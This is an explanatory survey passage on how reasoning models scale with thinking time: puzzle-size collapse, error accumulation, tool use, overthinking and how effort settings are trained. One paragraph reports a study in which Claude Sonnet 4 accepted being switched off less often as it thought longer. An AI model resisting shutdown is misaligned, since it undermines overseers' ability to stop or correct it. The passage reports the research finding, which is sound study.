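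This explanation reconciles many of the results. Yue and colleagues mostly tested school and competition maths, which pretraining covers heavily, and found that training sharpened abilities the model already had. The studies that found new ability mostly used tasks that pretraining had barely covered but whose parts the model knew. The explanation is convincing for small artificial worlds, where "too easy" and "too hard" have exact meanings, but nobody can say in advance which problems are just beyond a real model's pretraining.

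### Small open models and frontier training

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, because RLVR is expensive. R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and trained for 10,400 steps, compared with 450 in the run that Yue and colleagues followed. They leave open whether much more training would eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

*KARL* (2026) offers some evidence from a more realistic task, searching through documents. It reports that the trained agent solved problems beyond the abilities of its starting model, GLM 4.5 Air. The comparison allowed 16 attempts per question, which is too few to rule out sharpening, because base models in the maths experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

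Frontier training differs from the small experiments in ways that could make new ability either more or less likely. A larger base model has more skills that reinforcement learning could combine, and a long training run can move to harder problems as the model improves, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. But a larger model has also been trained on more text, so there are more subjects in which reinforcement learning can only sharpen abilities the model already has. Outsiders can't run the crossover test on closed models such as o1 without access to the base models. AI systems solved open mathematical problems in 2026, which they couldn't have done by simply recalling a published answer, but the proofs don't show which stage of training made them possible.

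## How far reasoning carries on harder problems, 2025 to 2026

Another way to look for a model's limits is to make a problem bigger while keeping its rules the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, did this with four puzzles. Every reasoning model tested fell to almost zero accuracy once the puzzles passed a certain size. The general press covered the paper after it came out in June 2025, and some critics took it as proof that reasoning models don't reason.

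### Puzzles of adjustable size

The Apple researchers used puzzles partly because competition scores are hard to interpret. People did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 while models did worse, which suggests that the models had seen some of the 2024 problems in training.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from the first peg to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
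| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, without moving backwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for *n* = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks into a given order, moving only top blocks | Roughly proportional to *n* |

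The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. Each model tried each size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per try. A simulator checked the moves, and a solution with even one illegal move counted as a failure.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. At medium sizes, the thinking models did better. Their accuracy collapsed at larger sizes than that of the other models, but on the largest puzzles both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves), and the thinking models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves).

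Reasoning traces got longer as the puzzles got larger, until about the size at which accuracy collapsed. They then got shorter, although most were well below the token limit. Traces shortened most in OpenAI's o3-mini and less in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this shortening as a limit on how far thinking can scale with difficulty.

They also put a solution method in the prompt, which hardly helped. This is a fair test of whether a model can follow instructions for the Tower of Hanoi, but it is less fair for Checker Jumping, where the method is a search that tries moves and backtracks. Working through such a search by hand can take far more steps than the solution itself.

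### Output limits, impossible puzzles and move lists

The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came from the design of the test. (Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

One objection was that a complete list of moves might not fit in the output. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need some 82,000, which is over the limit, so Apple's revised paper drops every size above 12. But the collapse came at around eight disks, whose solution takes only 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that this is well short of the limit. He then suggests that models cut their lists short anyway, and quotes one output that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That could explain an unfinished list, but not why the first wrong move with eight disks typically came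 around move 40 or 50.

The objection to River Crossing was right, because the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The original test counted those cases as failures. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and notes that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it reliably solved even 100 pairs with a boat for four. That version is easy despite its size, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this for 197 crossings in which no actor ever leaves their agent. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences work, so the number of pairs was a poor measure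 of difficulty. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, the version on which the models Apple tested had collapsed at three pairs, so that failure was not common to all reasoning models.

On the Tower of Hanoi, the replication mostly supports Apple's findings. The researchers asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position already reached, which removes the problem of long outputs. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks, with ten tries per size. Two copies of Gemini working in dialogue struggled from four disks on, often moving disks back and forth legally without finishing.

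Lawsen had also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves. They did this with "very high accuracy", though in too few trials to give a figure. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory. The result shows that the models know the method, but not that they can carry it out for hundreds of moves.

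### How small errors add up

Ten disks take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of a solution without any error is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the chance of success falls quickly even though the model is no worse at any single move.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
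|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | 3.8% |

Plotted against the number of disks, the values in the 99.9% column appear to collapse suddenly. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses nine adjustable puzzles, gives much the same explanation for the Tower of Hanoi.

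Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate, however, because the chance of a mistake on each move evidently rises with the size of the puzzle. With 10 disks, Claude's first mistake typically came around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but its accuracy there was nearly perfect. With 12 disks it sometimes failed before move 50.

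Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a reason. At each step of a long repetitive task, attention should pick out a few relevant tokens and ignore the rest, but it does so slightly imprecisely. These small errors build up over the length of the text, and the output changes only when their total is large enough to push the network towards a different token. Short tasks are therefore almost free of errors, because choosing a definite token wipes out anything below the threshold. The formula for accuracy has two parameters: a noise rate *r*, and the number of directions *q* in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

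accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. The next table sets *r* to 0.0001 and compares the result with independent errors, at a rate that gives the same accuracy for 100 steps.

| Steps | Accumulating noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

The first column stays near 100% for longer and then drops faster, which is more like what Apple saw. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. It fitted most of the results well, unlike the assumption that errors are independent.

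Their version of the Tower of Hanoi gives the model a rule for finding which disk to move, so it needs no planning. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the lowest 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third disk moves. They also relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed along the predicted curve as the number of moves grew. This is good evidence that the models failed to keep track of a long calculation rather than failing to find a method, although a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit for other reasons.

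The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. When the prompt forced the model to follow one procedure, the formula fit again, so the model may use different methods for numbers of different lengths. Raju and Netrapalli also reduced errors in long multiplications by having the smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each digit with its place, which makes the right digit easier to find. With the labels, Flash did better than Pro did without them.

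None of this explains River Crossing, where Claude's first error could come at move four of eleven. The difficulty there was finding any legal sequence of moves.

### What checking and running code change

The calculation for ten disks assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it checks each move and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, the error rate drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance of success rises from 36% to 90%. But the check must almost never replace a correct move with a wrong one. If it does so for one correct move in a thousand, the chance of success falls back to about where it started.

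Apple's traces show little useful checking on large puzzles. When Claude failed, it often settled on a wrong solution early and used its remaining tokens without abandoning it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related problem in ordinary models, which make more mistakes when the text already contains some of their own. Asking them to check their answers didn't fully fix this, but deleting the earlier turns helped. Reasoning models didn't have the problem, possibly because their traces don't refer back to earlier answers. *LEAD* (2026) studies a setup that removes all the history, giving the model only the current position and asking for one move and the position that follows. Earlier text can no longer mislead the model, but if it gives a wrong position, the next step still starts from that position.

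Letting models run code has a much larger effect. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests models on a hidden formula with many terms. Each term checks whether three specific variables out of twelve are all 1, and each example switches some terms on and others off. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of the active terms are true. The model is given the first *g* terms and 32 examples, and has to find the next term.

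To do this, the model must work out and cancel the known terms' contribution to each example. With 255 known terms, about half of them active in any example, this takes roughly 4,000 small checks. The prompt always gives the correct earlier terms, so mistakes in previous steps can't cause a failure. Guessing succeeds once in 220 tries. The table shows correct answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both at high effort.

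| Known terms | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, no code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures in the last row were server errors. Both models could evidently work out what to compute and write a program to compute it, but they couldn't carry out the computation in text.

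Another experiment with two small Qwen3 reasoning models separates running code from writing it. After a model had solved one step with a program, Koplow and colleagues left the program and its output in view, turned off code execution, and asked for the next step. Accuracy was at most 0.4%, and three rounds of revision didn't raise it. Having a correct method in the prompt was no more useful here than in Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment.

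Apple's researchers deliberately left out tools because they wanted to measure reasoning, not the ability to get answers. That was reasonable for their question, but their results don't predict how a model will do when it can run a program. They are more relevant to problems for which nobody can write a short exact program.

### Success against problem size

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, September 2026) measured how fast accuracy falls as problems get larger and how much a larger model helps. It tested five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models added up lists of numbers, checked whether brackets were properly nested, decided whether a string had an even or odd number of ones, and looked up an item in a list. Each task came in sizes from 2 to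 500 items, with 100 examples of each size.

Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of items *n*:

*p*(*n*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) exp(−*n*/ν).

Here *p*₀ is the accuracy on the smallest problems and *p*∞ is the floor for very large ones, which can be as high as 50% on a yes-or-no task because of guessing. The scale ν measures how large a problem the model can handle. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and about 364 for the largest. If *p*₀ is 1 and the floor is 0, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly 2% of the time and the largest 76%.

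The largest model has 47 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its scale, ν, is only 14 times as large. In the fitted curve for addition, ν grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling the parameters multiplies ν by about 1.6. The other tasks also showed diminishing returns.

Larger models didn't use clearly fewer tokens for their correct answers, and each of their tokens takes more compute. Length depended mainly on the problem. On the lookup task, doubling the number of items multiplied the token count by about 1.45. Laber and colleagues suggest that a method needs a certain number of operations whatever the model's size, and that training doesn't explicitly reward short answers.

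Independent errors would produce an exponential fall, so this result seems to contradict Raju and Netrapalli. The study can't settle the matter, because both statistical models it compared assume an exponential. It also tested only three sizes below 100, where the two theories differ most for a weak model. And the five models differ in more than size, since four are built on Qwen models and the largest on Llama.

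### Computation beyond the training limit

A model trained to reason within a budget of 100,000 tokens per problem may or may not do better with a million. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) uses the term "compute extrapolation" for performance that keeps rising as a model uses more computation per task than it did in training. The extra computation can be a longer trace, more agents, or more passes through a looped network.

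Tillman sets the limit *N* so that 99% of all training computation went to tasks that used at most *N* each. The remaining 1% allows for outliers, because one enormous training task would otherwise raise the limit without teaching the model much. Tillman then uses two numbers to describe what happens above *N*.

The *ceiling* is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising, so a model that improves up to 20*N* and no further has a ceiling of 20. The *slope* is the gain above *N* divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. Suppose a model scores 60% at *N*, and the curve fitted to smaller budgets predicts 72% at 10*N*. If the model reaches 66%, it has made half the predicted gain, so the slope there is 0.5. A slope of 1 would mean that the earlier trend continued, and a slope of 0 would mean that the extra computation produced no gain.

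Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not extrapolate, and that laboratories began to master this only in the year before the essay appeared in November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. *e3* (2025) supports the claim about early models. It tested several open models on AIME 2025 with up to 32,000 tokens, about one and a half to two times their training budgets, and found almost no gain between 16,000 and 32,000. This may be partly because many traces had already ended, so a higher limit could not affect them. According to *e3*, reinforcement learning can help, because penalising wrong answers pushes a model to try more approaches, and models trained this way extrapolate better than those that only imitate long traces. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) trains models with short budgets so that they keep improving with much longer ones.

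The second part is harder to check because outsiders don't know how much computation each training task used, so they can't locate *N* for a closed model, let alone measure a ceiling. If Tillman is right, a safety test that stops at an ordinary amount of computation could miss dangerous abilities that the same model would show with a hundred times as much.

### Frontier results in 2026

By September 2026, the strongest models were solving much harder problems than those in the 2025 tests. OpenAI's announcement that month, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from 83.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain can't be attributed to thinking, because OpenAI credits Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and lists only the best score at any effort setting.

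Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's results at six effort settings and with two versions of the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it writes for itself. OpenAI's adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

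| Effort setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the same model and tools. This is the clearest measurement of the effect of thinking among the frontier results, although "none" scored higher than "low", so scores don't simply rise with effort. (Astra can also reason without writing, so "none" may not mean no reasoning.) Changing the harness added between 36 and 81 points, depending on the setting. Some of that gain could still come from thinking, since the adapter saves the model from having to redo its thinking. With the adapter, every setting scored so close to 100% that there was little room to measure any effect of effort.

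In mathematics, models have gone beyond problems with known answers. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. OpenAI published an abridged version of Astra's reasoning with the proof, so a trace was certainly used, but there was no attempt without one for comparison.

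The largest result came from a different model. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to The Next Web, the agents took about 88 hours and cost millions of dollars. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent.

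That proof combines nearly everything that could raise performance. The team of agents was enormous, and the model was also better. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Questions over unpublished research by outside mathematicians also make it harder to judge how much the agents contributed. The proof might be a striking case of compute extrapolation if the model had trained only in much smaller teams, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

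A bill in the millions can come from a larger task, so it doesn't by itself show that models now need more thinking for the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs: models take on tasks that would have taken a person longer, and they use more computation relative to what a person would have cost. Navier–Stokes had been open as a prize problem since 2000, so the size of the task explains at least some of the cost.

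## How long a model should think, 2024 to 2026

A model can use 500 tokens or 50,000 on the same question, and the user pays more and waits longer when it uses more. DeepSeek-R1 didn't let users control how long it thought. It wrote long traces even for simple prompts and, as Raschka notes, had no built-in way to turn them off. By 2026 nearly every leading model had an effort setting. Choosing a setting well requires knowing how longer thinking affects accuracy on a given question, and early experiments seemed to give conflicting results.

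### Cutting a trace short or adding "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce o1's gains in accuracy from longer thinking. They collected 59,029 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model and kept 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%, although only about 54% of the traces reached the right answer. Fine-tuning on 1,000 questions picked at random gave a score of 36.7%.

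Budget forcing controls the length of a model's reasoning trace. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. To lengthen one, the software replaces the model's end marker with the word "Wait". In one example, a model counted the letter r in "raspberry", found two and began to end its trace. After "Wait" was added, it reread the question, counted again and found three.

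Adding "Wait" twice per problem raised the AIME score to 53.3%. Adding it more often raised the score to 56.7%, at an average of 7,320 tokens, but the score had stopped rising by the sixth addition. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often made the model loop repetitively. The test has only 30 problems, so the full gain is two problems. On MATH-500, the score stayed at 93.0% with two additions.

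Instructions in the prompt gave much less control. The model couldn't reliably count its own tokens. When the prompt changed the number of steps allowed, the model changed the length of each step and wrote about as much as before.

### Adding more and more thinking

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) pushed the same technique further in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, testing three small models distilled from R1 on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy first rose and then fell. In one, it rose from 82.2% with 385 tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980.

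They argue that even the early gain is partly an illusion, because longer thinking makes a model's answers more varied. Suppose answers lie on a line, the model's answers follow a bell curve, and the reward follows another bell curve centred on the right answer. If *d* is the distance between the two centres and *s*² is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is

(1 / √(2π*s*²)) × exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²).

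With *d* = 2 and a reward curve of variance 1, the average reward is 0.07 when the answers have a variance of 0.25. It rises to 0.12 at a variance of 3 and falls to 0.09 at 15. The average changes because a wider spread at first covers more of the reward curve and then scatters answers too far, while the model's typical answer gets no closer to the right one.

To test this, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers from the smallest model after each "Wait", and the answers became more varied. That fits the later decline but doesn't explain the early gain very well. A model that is right 82% of the time is already most likely to give the right answer on most questions, so more variation should lower its accuracy. Some of the early gain may also come from letting traces finish, since the researchers produced their shortest traces by cutting them off.

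In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced two 32-billion-parameter models to answer every 500 tokens, up to 16,000. The next table gives the models' accuracy on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Tokens of thinking | R1 distillation | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

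The diminishing returns are clear, but the decline at the end is not. The R1 model's score fell by 0.9 points, less than the 1.7 points that one problem is worth. Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers changed from right to wrong (losses) and from wrong to right (gains), and concluded that losses outnumber gains after about 7,000 tokens. Their counts can't be right as printed, because the 83 losses and 11 gains listed at 16,000 tokens would lower accuracy on 60 problems by far more than a point.

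Their reading of 80 individual losses is more informative. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one of these, it had correctly counted 220 arrangements by 4,000 tokens, but later wrote that it "may have overcounted" and changed the answer to 198. In 16 others, it tried a second valid method and made a mistake. In the last 10, the text degenerated into repetition.

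### Tasks on which longer thinking hurts

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, used tasks designed to bring out this kind of failure. The researchers varied the length of the models' thinking in two ways. In one, the prompt asked for a particular amount of thinking. In the other, each model answered every question five times without such a request, and the researchers ranked the five responses by length.

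The first of the four task categories is counting with distractions. A prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it thought longer. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

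In the second category, prediction from data, the model estimates a student's grade from habits such as study, sleep and stress. Hours of study predict the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 thought longer, its estimates depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Other models gave mixed results. Showing the models a few students with their grades largely fixed the problem.

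The third category is logic puzzles. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out which person has which job, house and so on. Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse on their longer responses, in which they tended to try every arrangement and express doubt about sound deductions. When the prompt set the amount of thinking, the pattern was less consistent, and o3 even improved on the largest puzzles.

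The last category, safety, includes a task that tests whether the model would accept being switched off. With more thinking, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that accepted it fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and R1's hardly changed. Sonnet's longer responses often included doubts about whether the preference they expressed was real. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

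These results show that longer thinking can hurt accuracy, but not that it usually does. On GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests, the same models kept their accuracy. Irrelevant material is common in real prompts, though, especially when a system adds search results. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also ranked five responses per question by length. Without distractions, longer responses did worse on two benchmarks and better on two others. With misleading documents in the prompt, they did worse on all four, for every model tested.

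### Dropping an idea too early

A long trace can also fail because the model never follows any idea far enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. In one example, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview had a workable approach within 411 tokens, but then used about 7,270 more on other ideas and finally guessed.

More than 70% of the wrong responses examined contained at least one idea that a grader judged good enough to reach the right answer. But when tested on 55 unsound ideas, the grader accepted about 18% of them. If such errors are independent, a response with ten unsound ideas has an 87% chance of containing at least one that the grader accepts, so grading errors could account for much of that 70%.

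Changing the model's behaviour on the same problems gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues lowered the score of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each idea, which cut the odds of choosing them to about a twentieth. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 responses per problem. R1's rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, and prompting R1 to finish every idea didn't help. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that switching ideas too early becomes more common as problems get harder.

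### Hard questions and long traces

Long traces are more often wrong, and many claims about overthinking are based on this. On AIME 2024, for instance, wrong responses from models like o1 contained 225% more tokens than correct ones. But models write more on hard questions and also get them wrong more often, so wrong responses would be longer even if thinking longer always helped.

Suppose a model answers one easy and one hard question 100 times each:

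| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard question | 4 of 20 right (20%) | 32 of 80 right (40%) |
| Both together | 76 of 100 right (76%) | 51 of 100 right (51%) |

Long traces do better on each question but 25 points worse overall, because most of them are about the hard question. The same problem affects Zhou and colleagues' attempt to show that the decline also happens without budget forcing. They let R1 stop by itself on AIME and MATH-500 problems, and found 71.9% accuracy for responses under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% for those over 12,000. The comparison mixes different questions, so it can't show the effect of the extra tokens.

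Comparing responses to the same question removes this problem. Wang and colleagues report that picking the shortest of 16 responses raised R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 73.8% to 83.2%, while voting raised it to 79.7%. So shorter responses are more often right even when difficulty is equal. But the extra length may be a result of going wrong rather than the cause. Muennighoff and colleagues, who saw the same pattern in s1, suggest that short responses took the right approach from the start, while long ones went wrong and had to backtrack. If so, cutting a long response short would not correct its approach.

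Measuring the effect of further thinking requires stopping a trace and continuing it from the same point. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) did this in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* with a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1. They found 379 points in its MATH-500 traces where the model would have answered correctly if stopped, and generated four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

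The starting points were all correct, so further thinking could only keep the answer or lose it. On a whole test, further thinking also corrects some wrong answers. An ideal stopping rule, given the correct answers and ending every trace at its best point, would have raised this model's accuracy only from 77.3% to 79.1%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 77.5% to 80.0%. It would have used 39% fewer tokens.

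Zhou, Rong and Lin also explain that some published curves decline because they average only the traces still running at each length. If three of four traces hold the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining two is 50%, down from 75%, although no answer has changed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among running traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running gained 20.0 points, but dropping the finished traces, which were mostly right, lowered the average by 24.4. This doesn't explain the decline in the curves from Ghosal and colleagues, which keep every question. Some of that decline may come from forcing the models to keep thinking, since they had not learned to continue past the point where they would normally stop.

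Overthinking therefore mostly wastes computation, at least in small models doing mathematics. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls overthinking "verbose" when it only wastes computation and "harmful" when it loses a correct answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models produced between 41% and 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures harm by forcing the model to answer at every step of its reasoning and comparing the best accuracy at any step with the accuracy at the end. This exaggerates the harm somewhat, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

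### How developers train effort settings

The simplest way to shorten traces is to include length in the reward. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses this version in its experiments:

*r* = *y* − *L*/*L*ₘₐₓ,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the length of the trace and *L*ₘₐₓ the maximum. With a maximum of 16,000 tokens, a right answer earns 0.75 after 4,000 tokens and 0.25 after 12,000. If every response to a hard question is wrong, only length separates them, so the model learns to give up quickly. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes several remedies. One of them, Autothink, lowers the reward of right answers as they get longer but raises that of wrong ones.

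To make thinking length adjustable, developers add an effort label to the prompt during training and vary the length penalty with the label. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models take a line in the prompt that sets the effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained them, but Raschka describes two likely methods, which can be combined. Reinforcement learning can apply a heavy length penalty under the "low" label and a light one or none under "high". Supervised fine-tuning can pair each label with example responses of suitable length.

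Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, an open model from July 2026, takes a number between 0 and 1 instead of a label. Its reward is probably close to

accuracy − λ(*e*) × tokens,

where λ(*e*) is the cost per token at effort *e*, although the company hasn't published the exact formula. Suppose 4,000 more tokens would raise the chance of a right answer by 10 points. At a cost of 0.00001 per token, they cost 0.04 and are worth writing. At 0.00005 they cost 0.2, and the model does better to stop.

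Other developers rely more on mixed data. Qwen3 was trained on examples with a trace and examples with an empty one, each with a matching instruction in the prompt. The software can also force a direct answer by inserting an empty trace. According to Hariri and colleagues, LG's EXAONE 4.0 was also trained on a mix of reasoning and ordinary responses. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for V4's three modes, each with its own length penalty and context window (the amount of text it can handle), then distilled them into one model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned its medium setting from gpt-oss traces. Users can combine its settings with a hard token limit, which works like budget forcing.

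A model can also learn to follow a limit stated in tokens. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes adding "Think for maximum N tokens" to the prompts, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384, and penalising responses that missed them. But *E1* points out that a user who sets such a limit has to guess how hard the question is. Its method trains for relative effort instead, so the model still writes more on harder questions. In *e1* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, control learned on maths questions carried over to other subjects.

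Training a model under one fixed token limit can make it less accurate when it is later allowed more tokens. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The model's accuracy on AIME rose by 34.8 points when the test had the same limit. When the test allowed 64,000 tokens, the trained model scored 30.2 points below the original, because it stopped after about 5,000 tokens on average instead of 27,000.

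### What a higher setting buys

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared the effort settings of eight models on AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond and two tests of agents. In mathematics, more effort nearly always helped. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 72.3% at low effort to 97.3% at extra high, and Kimi K3 from 65.7% to 90.7% at maximum. Results on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, were less orderly:

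| Model | No reasoning | Low | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | not offered | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, because each model tried each task once per setting. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from images, found a similar split between models. High effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

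Each of the eight models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. When Sol went from high to extra high, it lost eight tasks and gained five. Chance alone can produce this pattern, so it does not by itself show overthinking. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at both settings, one run at each will show a loss 16% of the time and a gain equally often.

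Sun and colleagues checked this with published results on 113 software tasks, where five of the models had four runs per setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Between high and extra high, Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7, while Sol lost 3 and gained 2. Losses occurred between every pair of neighbouring settings, but at rates comparable to chance. The study therefore shows that higher effort can fail on a task that lower effort solved, but it doesn't show that higher effort makes such tasks harder.

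The extra cost is much more certain. On tasks that a model solved at every reasoning setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. But turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. On such tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and made an average of 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

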